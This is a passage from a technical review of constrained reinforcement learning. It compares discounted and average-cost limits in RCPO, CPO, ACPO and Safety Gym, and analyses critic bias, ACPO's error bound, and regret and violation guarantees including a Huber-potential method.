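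Wachi and colleagues list RCPO among the methods for limits on discounted cost, but Tessler and colleagues designed it for other kinds of limit too. They tested it with limits on a robot's average torque and a rover's probability of crashing.

The version of the algorithm that Tessler and colleagues set out in full discounts costs from the time of each action and does not also weight the policy update by $\gamma^t$. A hazard at step 900 therefore counts in full against an action that causes it immediately. But the algorithm underweights costs that come long after the action that caused them, whether that action is early or late in the episode.

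Suppose the robot has 20 chances to take a shortcut during the first 500 steps, and each shortcut earns an immediate reward of 1. Ten are direct shortcuts, which put the robot in a hazard for one step immediately. The other ten are delayed shortcuts, which force it to spend five steps in hazards 300 steps later. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a delayed shortcut has a discounted cost of about 0.24, compared with 1 for a direct shortcut, even though it leads to five times as many hazard steps.

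| How the robot chooses | Direct shortcuts | Delayed shortcuts | Hazard steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy within the budget of 25 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 13 |
| Discounted critic, multiplier based on episode cost | 0 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Limit of 2.5 on discounted cost | Depends on timing | 10 | At least 50 | At least 10 |
| Limit of 25 on discounted cost | 10 | 10 | 60 | 20 |

With a discounted critic and a multiplier based on episode cost, the robot starts by taking every shortcut, which takes 60 hazard steps in total. This exceeds the budget, so the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 1, the robot gives up the direct shortcuts, but this removes only ten hazard steps. The multiplier keeps rising to about 4.2, where the robot is indifferent to the delayed shortcuts and can take five of them on average. The robot then meets the budget, but it gave up the wrong shortcuts first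 and earns less than half of the best possible reward.

If the limit applies to discounted cost instead, the robot can exceed the budget even after training has converged. All ten delayed shortcuts fit under the rate rule's limit of 2.5, and all 20 shortcuts fit under a limit of 25. The multiplier does not correct this, because the discounted cost is already within its limit.

A multiplier based on episode cost can also fail to enforce the budget. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the original limit if, among other conditions, every local minimum of the discounted cost also meets that limit. Their example is a robot that uses no torque, which minimises both discounted and average torque.

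The earlier example of the robot in a corner shows how this condition can fail. Staying in the corner has the lower discounted cost, but its total cost over an episode is 250, against 50 for leaving. Suppose both earn the same reward and the budget is 60. For any positive multiplier, the robot prefers to stay. Its measured cost therefore remains at 250, above the budget, and the multiplier keeps rising without changing the robot's choice. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that discounted cost may be an unsafe guide when their condition fails.

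In tests on six simulated robots with average torque limited to 25%, RCPO's final averages ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, slightly exceeding the limit for three robots. On the HalfCheetah robot, RCPO earned a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, while training with either of the two fixed penalties that kept torque below 25% produced a reward slightly below zero. These tasks are an easy test of the discounted penalty that guides RCPO's training, because torque adds to the cost in the same step that the robot applies it.

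The rover experiment compared RCPO with a standard method that trains the policy on the full measured cost. RCPO learned faster and its results varied less. This supports using a discounted critic inside the algorithm, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from discounting and how much from having a critic.

Some later work describes RCPO without this separation. *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020) presents RCPO's constraint as a discounted sum. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) adapts RCPO to another learning algorithm. It updates the multiplier with a long-term penalty value and suggests using a discounted sum for that value. The multiplier would then no longer correct for the difference between discounted and episode cost.

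### How Safety Gym keeps score

Safety Gym reports a cost at every step, but how those costs are added up depends on the algorithm, and the designer sets the limit. In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues limited the expected undiscounted cost to 25 per episode.

Ray and colleagues reported the average reward and average cost of an episode, along with the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate includes harm the robot does while it is still learning. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode used exactly the budget of 25. They concede that training with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as steady training, and that early harm can have little effect on the cost rate of a very long run.

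"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" ranks any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that meets it, however much reward it earns. Among agents that meet the limit, one is better than another if it does better on either reward or cost rate and no worse on the other.

To combine results from 18 environments, they divided each score by unconstrained PPO's score. For the constraint, they used only the cost above the limit of 25, so an agent below the limit scores 0. The table shows the averages at the end of training, with three random seeds per environment.

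| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

If unconstrained PPO averaged 60 hazard steps in an environment, these excess scores would mean about 46 hazard steps for CPO and 26 for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO earned much more reward, but it ranks below the Lagrangian methods because it exceeded the limit in nearly every environment.

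However, the Lagrangian methods did not always solve the task. With the four-legged Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the limit, with an excess of 0.021, but learned almost nothing useful, with a normalised reward of 0.0.

### Does discounting explain CPO's poor result?

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's worse performance to approximation errors, but they didn't test this explanation. They also don't say whether their critics discounted cost or which cost the algorithms compared with the limit of 25. Their results still make it unlikely that CPO did worse because it applied this limit to discounted cost.

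CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian must have compared the limit of 25 with something much closer to episode cost than to discounted cost. In five of the six Point environments, the learning curves of the unconstrained agents stay below 200 hazard steps per episode, which at a steady rate and a discount factor of 0.99 is a discounted cost below 20. A discounted limit of 25 would therefore have had no effect in these environments, and the constrained algorithms should have behaved much like the unconstrained ones. But the average excess across the Point environments was 0.353 for CPO and 0.014 for TRPO-Lagrangian, compared with 0.975 for unconstrained TRPO.

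Discounting could still have distorted CPO's predictions. Suppose CPO is $e$ hazard steps over the limit and chooses an update with a predicted cost reduction of $e$. If the prediction leaves out $b$ hazard steps, the new policy is $b$ over the limit. The next update is chosen to remove this excess, but with the same prediction error the policy ends up $b$ over again. Training with a learned multiplier can't settle at this excess, because the multiplier keeps rising for as long as the measured cost is over the limit.

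This simple model would explain why the Lagrangian methods met the limit despite their own approximation errors. It doesn't show what caused CPO's error, since $b$ could come from discounting, an inaccurate critic, the linear approximation or sampling noise.

Discounting probably contributed little. A Safety Gym robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard, often soon after the action that steered it there. Even after a 30-step delay, a discount factor of 0.99 retains 74% of the cost.

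Ray and colleagues also left out CPO's extra cost for approaching unsafe states. In the original experiments, it almost fully offset CPO's approximation errors, although CPO nearly met its limits without it. The Safety Gym tasks may also be harder, as Ray and colleagues suggest, partly because the layout changes every episode. Approximation error is therefore a more likely explanation for CPO's excess cost than discounting. A direct test would be to train CPO with several discount factors, keeping everything else the same, and check whether the excess cost falls as the factor approaches 1.

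### Critics that underestimate cost

A cost critic can also misestimate the discounted cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that critics tend to underestimate it because the algorithm looks for actions with low estimated costs.

Suppose two actions both have a true discounted cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. If the errors are independent, the lower estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. An algorithm that chooses the action with the lower estimate therefore underestimates the cost on average. The critic also learns from its own estimates for later states, which can pass the error back to earlier ones.

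Gao and colleagues looked for this bias in CPO and in PID Lagrangian, which adjusts its multiplier using the current excess cost, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They compared the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low during training, but the paper shows the size of the error only in graphs.

This error is separate from the effect of discounting, because the true values in the comparison are also discounted. Even a perfect critic would estimate a cost of only 0.65 for the robot with a dangerous second half.

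Errors in the critic matter more because of how these algorithms estimate advantages. *Generalised advantage estimation* gives the most direct weight to costs observed soon after an action, and the critic supplies most of the information about later ones. A setting between 0 and 1, separate from the discount factor, controls how quickly the direct weight fades. With Gao and colleagues' values of 0.95 for this setting and 0.99 for the discount factor, a cost 50 steps later has a direct weight of about 5%, compared with 61% from discounting alone.

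For their ant and humanoid robots, Achiam and colleagues set this value to 0.5, which reduces the direct weight to about 0.1% after ten steps. A value of 1 had led CPO to overestimate the size of the cost gradient and take unsafe steps, but 0.92 worked nearly as well as 0.5. An exact critic would account for the later costs that lose direct weight, but if the critic underestimates them, the error carries over to the policy.

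Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It increases this cost when the critic's estimates are too low, reduces it when they are too high, and phases it out over time. They trained each agent for ten million steps with six random seeds, a cost limit of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. MICE reduced violations compared with CPO and PID Lagrangian while earning similar or higher rewards, and its estimation error approached zero.

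Some of the improvement may come from stricter constraints rather than a more accurate critic, because the extra cost also counts towards the limit and leaves less of it for real hazards. Gao and colleagues partly address this by replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants reduced the reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3, so making every state look more costly was not enough. They also tried using the higher of two separate critics' estimates, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

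### What recent papers limit and report

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) still describes a limit on expected discounted cost as the standard form of a CMDP. It presents this form as natural for quantities such as fuel or total exposure, but less suitable for limits that apply at every moment, such as the load on a joint.

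One proposed safety limit is based on survival. Each violation reduces the probability that an imaginary process continues. The policy must give this process at least a chosen probability of lasting until a random end time. A violation doesn't have to stop the real robot.

The end time has the same distribution as in the stopping argument for discounting, so late violations again count for little. Suppose the robot is safe for 500 steps and then commits a violation that is certain to end the imaginary process. At a discount factor of 0.99, the process reaches its random end time before the violation with probability 0.993. The robot would therefore meet a 99% survival requirement even though it commits the violation in every 1,000-step episode.

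Milosevic and colleagues also prove that a single survival probability doesn't generally bound the discounted cost. They construct a small example in which the survival probability stays the same while the discounted cost grows without bound. For designers who care about total cost, they recommend a constraint on the sum of the costs.

Papers that use the same benchmark budget can describe it differently. Moghimi and Ávila Pires take benchmark limits to apply to undiscounted cost, while Gao and colleagues use Safety Gym's limit of 25 but define their constraint on a discounted sum of costs, with a discount factor of 0.99.

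Gao and colleagues also describe their learning curves as showing discounted cost, but the curves probably show episode cost. They report that CPO exceeded the limit of 25 in a task where a simulated car has to reach a series of goals. In Safety Gym's version of this task, even unconstrained agents averaged fewer than 100 hazard steps per episode, which at a steady rate is a discounted cost below 10. A discounted cost above 25 is therefore unlikely unless the newer version is much more dangerous.

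A similar check can help with other papers that don't make their cost measure clear. If an unconstrained agent's discounted cost is already below the stated limit, a discounted constraint should have no effect. If the constrained agent is much safer anyway, the algorithm is probably comparing the limit with a different measure of cost.

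## Learning under a limit on average cost

Setting the discount factor to 1 does not turn CPO into an algorithm for average cost. CPO predicts a new policy's cost from the states that the current policy visits, and its guarantee depends on a bound on the error in that prediction. On the scale of a cost per step, the bound for a current policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$ is

$$(1-\gamma)\bigl(J_\gamma(\pi') - J_\gamma(\pi)\bigr) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr] + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(\pi',\pi)\bigr].$$

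The first term on the right is the predicted change in cost and the second is the largest possible error. $D$ is the *total variation* between the two policies in a state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions.

If the policies differ by 0.001 on average and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the error term is about 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.99$, close to the running example's limit of 0.025. It rises to 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.999$ and to 2 at $\gamma = 0.9999$, where the bound is useless because a step costs at most 1. Zhang and Ross (2021) prove in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* that the reward versions of this bound, for CPO and TRPO, fall to minus infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

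The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a different action now can lead the robot through different states for the rest of the run. The discounted bound covers the worst case, in which the difference lasts until discounting makes it negligible, but without discounting the difference could last forever.

CPO may still work at a high discount factor even when the bound is vacuous, because it never computes the bound and only keeps its updates small. But without a useful bound, there is no guarantee that a small update has a small effect on the average cost.

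### A bound that depends on mixing

If a policy mixes, the effect of one different action fades even without discounting. Zhang and Ross build their bound on this. They define the advantage with the bias function $h$ and the average cost $g$ of the current policy:

$$\bar A_c^{\pi}(s,a) = c(s,a) - g + \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

In a unichain model, the average cost $g'$ of the new policy then satisfies an exact formula:

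$$g' - g = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[\bar A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr].$$

This follows from averaging the advantage over the new policy's stationary distribution $d_{\pi'}$. The cost averages to $g'$, and the two bias terms cancel because one step of the new policy leaves its stationary distribution unchanged.

The algorithm has to use $d_\pi$ instead of $d_{\pi'}$, since it has data only from the current policy. The resulting error is at most $2\epsilon$ times the total variation between the two distributions, with $\epsilon$ now computed from the new advantage. For ergodic models, Zhang and Ross prove that this total variation is at most

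$$(\kappa^* - 1)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\bigl[D(\pi',\pi)\bigr].$$

Here $\kappa$ is *Kemeny's constant*, the expected number of steps a policy takes to reach a state drawn at random from its stationary distribution. It is the same for every starting state. $\kappa^*$ is the largest $\kappa$ of any policy.

The new error term has $\kappa^*-1$ where the old one has $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For a robot that moves between clear floor and hazards, $\kappa - 1$ equals the span of the bias, so it is 0.975 for the earlier policy that stays in a hazard for one step at a time and 97.5 for the one that gets stuck for 100 steps. If every policy mixes quickly, the average-cost bound is much tighter than the discounted one.

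A single slow policy can make the bound loose, though, because $\kappa^*$ covers all policies. In the loading bay example, where someone rescues the robot with probability 1 in 10,000 per step, $\kappa - 1$ comes close to 10,000 for policies that almost never enter the bay. If no one ever rescues the robot, the model isn't ergodic and the bound doesn't apply.

### An error in ACPO's version of the bound

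Agnihotri and colleagues present ACPO as the first practical algorithm of its kind for average-cost constraints. It replaces $\kappa^*$ with a factor based on the eigenvalues of a policy's transition matrix. The eigenvalues other than 1 also describe how quickly the policy mixes, and ACPO's factor $\sigma^*$ is the largest value of $(1-\lambda)^{-1/2}$ over these eigenvalues $\lambda$ and over all policies. For the policy that gets stuck for 100 steps, $(1-\lambda)^{-1/2}$ is about 10, while $\kappa - 1$ is 97.5. Agnihotri and colleagues describe their bound as tighter and easier to compute.

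This bound is too tight to hold in general. Suppose a robot on clear floor enters a hazard with probability 0.01 at each step, and a gentle manoeuvre frees it from a hazard with the same probability, so it spends half its time in hazards. A hard manoeuvre would free it with probability 0.91, and a new policy uses the hard manoeuvre on an average of one in 90 hazard steps. The robot now leaves a hazard with probability 0.02 at each step, so its average cost falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

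| | Change in the stationary distribution | Highest average cost after the update |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| ACPO's eigenvalue bound | 0.039 | 0.289 |
| Bound with Kemeny's constant | 0.278 | 0.528 |

The cost predicted from the current policy's states is 0.25, and each bound adds its own allowance for error. With a limit of 0.3, the eigenvalue bound would wrongly certify the new policy as safe. The bound with Kemeny's constant holds, but it is too loose to show even that the cost has fallen.

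This error affects the published guarantee on how far one update can exceed the limit, but not ACPO's updates, because ACPO never computes $\sigma^*$.

### How ACPO updates a policy

ACPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted average reward, subject to

$$g_k + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[\bar A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_k}}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\bigr] \le \delta.$$

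The first condition has the same form as CPO's, but without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the limit $d$ is a cost per step. The second defines the *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the predictions to be reliable. Distance here is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, another way of comparing action probabilities. As in CPO, the algorithm replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, then solves the resulting problem exactly.

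Agnihotri and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.0001 in every task. If the guarantee uses Kemeny's constant, an exact update from a policy within the limit can exceed the limit by at most $(\kappa^*-1)\,\epsilon\sqrt{2\delta}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 0.0014 if $\kappa^*-1$ is 0.975, but 0.14 if it is 97.5, which is over five times the limit of 0.025. A robot that mixes slowly would need a much smaller trust region for the same bound.

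To estimate the advantage, ACPO averages the cost per step over a batch of data. It subtracts this average from each cost and trains a critic to estimate the bias function from the differences. The method is generalised advantage estimation without the discount factor. The direct weight on observed costs is still multiplied by 0.95 at each step, so a cost 50 steps later has a weight of about 8%.

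The average can be hard to measure from a single batch of 2,500 steps. If hazards occur independently with probability 0.025, the standard error of the measured rate is about 0.003. For the policy that gets stuck for 100 steps at a time, the standard error is about 0.043, so one batch can't show whether the policy meets a limit of 0.025.

When no policy in the trust region meets the predicted limit, ACPO uses a recovery step. Let $u$ be the gradient of the predicted reward, $v$ the gradient of the predicted cost and $H$ the matrix that describes how the divergence grows as the parameters change. The change in the parameters is

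$$-\sqrt{2\delta}\left[t\,\frac{H^{-1}v}{\sqrt{v^{\top}H^{-1}v}} + (1-t)\,\frac{H^{-1}u}{\sqrt{u^{\top}H^{-1}u}}\right].$$

With $t = 1$ this is CPO's recovery step, which only reduces cost. A smaller $t$ also reduces reward, and Agnihotri and colleagues argue that lower reward goes with lower cost in their tasks. In other tasks, lower reward could go with higher cost. At their setting of $t = 0.75$, the predicted cost still always falls by at least half as much as with $t = 1$. They found that 0.75 and 1 worked best across the tasks, so the reward term seems to matter little.

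ACPO then shrinks the step by a quarter, up to ten times, until the new policy meets the constraints. If it never does, ACPO leaves the policy unchanged. Taken literally, this rule would usually block recovery steps, because ACPO tries them only when it predicts that no small step can meet the limit. The algorithm's outline requires "approximate" satisfaction of the constraints, so the code presumably accepts some policies that are still over the limit.

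### What ACPO's experiments show

Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO on six simulated tasks. In the Circle and Gather tasks, the agent is either a point mass or a four-legged ant. In Circle, it earns reward for moving in a circle and incurs a cost if the circle is too wide. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting green balls and incurs a cost for collecting red ones. In Grid, the agent controls the traffic lights of a small road network, and no light should stay red for more than five seconds. In Bottleneck, it controls some of the vehicles in merging traffic and should not hold up the others for more than ten seconds.

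The researchers trained each algorithm five times on each task, for 100,000 steps per run. After every 1,000 steps, they ran the current policy ten times for 1,000 steps each and recorded its average reward and cost. They trained CPO, PCPO and PPO with a discount factor of 0.999. The other baselines were ATRPO, Zhang and Ross's average-reward version of TRPO, and BVF-PPO, which converts the limit on total cost into limits on individual states.

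| Task | ACPO's reward compared with CPO | ACPO's reward compared with PCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 52.5% higher | 36.1% higher |
| Ant-Gather | 41.1% higher | 61.5% higher |

ACPO met the limit in Ant-Gather, and in Point-Gather it earned a higher reward with no more violations than CPO or PCPO. It exceeded the limit more in Grid and Bottleneck, which Agnihotri and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the behaviour the agent has to learn.

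These gains are in reward. The paper reports average costs only as learning curves, and a test of 1,000 steps measures the episode cost divided by 1,000, not the long-run average. In such a test, the policy computed at a discount factor of 0.999, under which the robot slowly leaves for the loading bay, would have a measured cost of only 0.0127 per step, although its long-run average cost is 1. The Gather tasks fit the average criterion only if new balls replace the ones the agent collects. Otherwise every policy eventually earns no reward and incurs no cost, so both long-run averages are 0.

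The comparison with CPO also doesn't isolate the effect of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.999, the effective horizon is as long as a test, so the discounted objective is fairly close to what the tests measure. CPO may have done worse because a high discount factor makes its estimates noisier, or because its recovery step is different.

In the tests, the agent also followed a deterministic version of its policy, which can have a different cost from the randomised version that the constraint applied to in training.

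The results for PPO and ATRPO are even harder to interpret. Neither algorithm handles constraints, so Agnihotri and colleagues put a hand-picked weight between 0.45 and 0.60 on cost and the rest on reward, which amounts to a fixed penalty of about 0.8 to 1.5 per unit of cost. In four tasks, both algorithms earned the least reward while exceeding the limits. But fixed penalties have known weaknesses, and the experiments did not include ATRPO with a learned multiplier, which would be the natural comparison for ACPO. Agnihotri and colleagues also report that no weight between 0 and 1 met the limit in three of the tasks. Since a weight of 1 ignores reward entirely, these baselines apparently failed to minimise cost even when it was their only objective.

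### Measuring harm during learning

ACPO's guarantee concerns a single update, made with exact estimates. A separate line of research bounds the total harm that a robot does while it learns an unknown model in one endless run. Let $J_r^*$ be the best average reward of a feasible policy. After $N$ steps, the *regret* and the *cumulative violation* are

$$R_N = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\bigl(J_r^* - r_t\bigr), \qquad C_N = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\bigl(c_t - d\bigr).$$

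If both grow more slowly than $N$, the robot's average reward approaches at least the best feasible value and its average cost comes down to the limit or below. The rate of growth determines how long this takes. The next table shows when the average cost comes within 10% of a limit of 0.025 if the violation is exactly $\sqrt N$, $N^{2/3}$ or $N^{3/4}$, although real bounds have much larger constants.

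| Cumulative violation | Steps needed | Time at ten steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt N$ | 160,000 | 4.4 hours |
| $N^{2/3}$ | 64 million | 74 days |
| $N^{3/4}$ | 25.6 billion | 81 years |

None of these rates guarantees that a single episode stays within budget. Even with a constant of 1, a violation bound of $\sqrt N$ allows about 32 hazard steps beyond the budget of 25 in the first 1,000 steps.

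The violation is also a signed sum, so safe steps can offset unsafe ones. A robot that avoids hazards for 39,000 steps and then spends 1,000 steps in a row in a hazard has a cumulative violation of $1{,}000 - 0.025 \times 40{,}000 = 0$. A limit on average cost permits the same behaviour, but a report of "zero violation" doesn't mean that the robot was never unsafe.

Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper on average-reward learning relies on such surpluses. For ergodic models, it gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt N$ and a violation that stops growing with $N$. The algorithm uses a slightly stricter limit than the real one, and the resulting surplus offsets the overruns from early training. The stricter limit reduces the reward, but the tightening is smaller for longer runs, which keeps the regret at order $\sqrt N$.

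However, the constant is enormous. It includes the fifth power of the mixing time divided by the square of the gap between the limit and the cost of a safer policy. With a mixing time of 100 steps and a gap of 0.025, this ratio alone is 16 trillion.

### Why constraints make the guarantees harder

Algorithms with such guarantees usually plan as if the uncertain parts of the model were as favourable as the data allow. The harm from a mistake depends on the span of the bias, which is how much the value of the future varies between states. Without constraints, the span can't be too large, because a robot in a bad state can always travel to a better one. With a constraint, the journey may incur more cost than the limit allows, and the usual proof no longer works. Chen and colleagues argue that Agarwal and colleagues missed this difficulty in two 2021 papers and that the results in those papers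 appear to be wrong.

For weakly communicating models, Chen and colleagues divide a run of $N$ steps into blocks of $H$ steps and plan each block as a separate episode. The planner ignores what happens after a block ends, so each of the $N/H$ blocks can lose up to one bias span of reward. Errors in the estimated model add a loss of order $\sqrt{HN}$, since values within a block can differ by up to $H$. The two losses balance when $H = N^{1/3}$, which gives regret of order $N^{2/3}$. For a run of a million steps, the blocks are 100 steps long and each source loses about 10,000, ignoring constants.

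A second version of the algorithm requires the planned values to have a small span. This removes the extra factor of $\sqrt H$, and blocks of about $\sqrt N$ steps then give regret of order $\sqrt N$. But the set of plans that meet the requirement is generally not convex, and nobody knows an efficient way to search it.

Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2023), in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study finite models in which every policy mixes. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023) study *linear* models, where the transition probabilities are linear functions of a known list of features, so the number of states can be very large. Their efficient algorithm for weakly communicating models reaches only $N^{3/4}$, because it allows values to differ by as much as the length of a block.

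Yu and colleagues' May 2026 paper, which proved strong duality for weakly communicating models, improves this to $N^{2/3}$. It cuts off any estimated value that exceeds the lowest one by more than the known bias spans allow. The duality result then solves another problem, which is that a learner can earn more than the best feasible policy by breaking the limit, so that its regret is negative. Strong duality limits what each unit of violation can buy:

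$$R_N \ge -\lambda^* C_N - \text{a term of order } \sqrt N.$$

If the learner's regret plus a larger price times its violation is small, neither part can hide a large violation.

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, achieve a rate of order $\sqrt N$ with an efficient algorithm. They believe it is the first efficient algorithm to do so for finite weakly communicating models. Their paper, dated September 2026, is also the source of the table's figures for Singh and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues. The rates omit logarithms and constants.

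| Work | Model | Regret | Violation | Efficient? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Finite, unichain | $N^{2/3}$ | $N^{2/3}$ | Yes | Bounds hold in expectation; every policy mixes at a uniform rate |
| Chen and colleagues | Finite, ergodic | $\sqrt N$ | Constant | Yes | Known mixing time, hitting time and gap below the limit |
| Chen and colleagues | Finite, weakly communicating | $N^{2/3}$ | $N^{2/3}$ | Yes | Known bias spans |
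| Chen and colleagues, with span limits | Finite, weakly communicating | $\sqrt N$ | $\sqrt N$ | No | Known bias spans |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Linear, weakly communicating | $\sqrt N$ | $\sqrt N$ | No | Best policy belongs to a given class |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Linear, weakly communicating | $N^{3/4}$ | $N^{3/4}$ | Yes | An optimal stationary policy exists |
| Yu and colleagues, May 2026 | Linear, weakly communicating | $N^{2/3}$ | $N^{2/3}$ | Yes | Known bias spans and gap below the limit |
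| Yu and colleagues, September 2026 | Finite, weakly communicating | $\sqrt N$ | $\sqrt N$ | Yes | Known bias spans and gap below the limit |

Chen and colleagues describe Singh and colleagues' setting as ergodic, whereas the September paper lists it as unichain. All the results for weakly communicating models require an optimal stationary policy with the same average reward and cost from every starting state. The workshop and parking bay example has no such policy. No algorithm can improve on order $\sqrt N$ for both quantities at once, apart from logarithmic factors.

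The table covers only finite and linear models, while ACPO trains neural networks. According to Yu and colleagues, results for general policies like these require ergodic or unichain models, and the bounds include approximation errors that can grow in proportion to $N$. If they do, a robot's average cost per step could stay above its limit by a fixed amount forever.

### The Huber potential

The September paper avoids a learned multiplier because each change in the multiplier changes the reward that the robot plans for. With one update per block, these changes add a term of order $\sqrt{HN}$, or $N^{3/4}$ when blocks are $\sqrt N$ steps long, to the bound.

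Yu and colleagues instead add the cumulative violation to the state, much as Sauté RL adds the remaining budget. The violation $z$ starts at 0 and changes by $c_t - d$ at each step, apart from a little rounding. The robot then plans for the reward

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a *Huber potential*, a curve that is quadratic at first and then straight:

$$\Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0, & z \le 0,\\[2pt] \Lambda z^2/(2W), & 0 < z \le W,\\[2pt] \Lambda\,(z - W/2), & z > W. \end{cases}$$

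The slope of $\Phi$ acts as the weight on each unit of cost, and it changes with the state according to a fixed rule. It is 0 while the robot has a surplus, rises steadily once the robot is over the limit, and stays at $\Lambda$ when $z$ is above $W$.

The algorithm sets $W = \sqrt N$ and $\Lambda = 2/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the gap between the limit and the average cost of some safer policy. In the one-state example, the limit is 0.025 and the safe action has zero cost, so $\rho = 0.025$ and $\Lambda = 80$. For a run of a million steps, $W = 1{,}000$. The risky action has a reward of 1, so the robot takes it until the price reaches 1, at $z = 12.5$. Ignoring the bonus for exploration, the robot takes 37 or 38 risky steps in the first block of 1,000 and 25 in each later block. It ends the run only about 12 or 13 hazard steps over the limit.

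When the robot adds up the new rewards over a run, every potential cancels except the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\tilde r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r_t - \Phi(z_N).$$

Only the final overrun counts, so the method doesn't discourage a robot from taking its 25 hazard steps in a row.

The proof also depends on this cancellation. Standard methods for unconstrained learning show that $R_N + \Phi(z_N)$ is at most of order $\sqrt N$. Since $\Phi$ is never negative, the same bound holds for the regret $R_N$. To bound the violation, the proof uses strong duality, which implies that the regret is at least about $-\lambda^* z_N$. It follows that $\Phi(z_N) - \lambda^* z_N$ is also at most of order $\sqrt N$. The optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ is at most $1/\rho$, which is half of $\Lambda$, so for large $z$ the potential $\Phi(z)$ rises faster than $\lambda^* z$. Therefore $z_N$ is at most of order $\sqrt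 N$.

A purely quadratic penalty would not work as well because its price is unbounded. With the same curvature, a robot 100,000 hazard steps over the limit would face a price of 8,000, and rewards that large would weaken the bound. The quadratic part of the Huber potential makes the price change slowly enough that, over a block of $\sqrt N$ steps, the resulting error stays below a constant.

Adding $z$ to the state gives the robot nothing new to learn, since Yu and colleagues assume that rewards and costs are known and deterministic. The robot estimates only the original transition probabilities, and it combines data from all values of $z$. But it has to plan for every value of $z$, and a run of a million steps has about four billion of them. The running time grows as $S^2 A N^{5/2}$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $N$ steps. With 100 squares and 5 actions, that is about $5 \times 10^{19}$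 operations. "Efficient" here means only that the running time grows as a polynomial, which doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is fast enough for a robot.

The guarantee is also useful only for very long runs. The bound on violation includes a factor of $S^2A$, which is 50,000 for the same room. Even if the bias spans add up to only 1, and ignoring logarithms, $50{,}000\sqrt N$ is larger than $N$, so the bound allows a hazard at every step, until the run reaches 2.5 billion steps, or about eight years at ten steps a second.

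In practice the algorithm can do much better than its bound. Yu and colleagues tested it in ten runs of 32,000 steps on a small chain of states where the most rewarding policy breaks the limit. Its regret and violation grew more slowly than the number of steps, and both were lower than those of the May paper's algorithm. Chen and colleagues' efficient algorithm had negative regret because it kept breaking the limit. Its violation grew in proportion to the number of steps, as did that of Ghosh and colleagues' efficient algorithm. 32,000 steps is far too few for the theoretical guarantees to apply, so these results don't contradict them. The baselines were also sensitive to the size of their exploration bonus. At some setting, each had regret or violation that grew in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the new algorithm avoided this at its standard bonus and at every smaller one tested.
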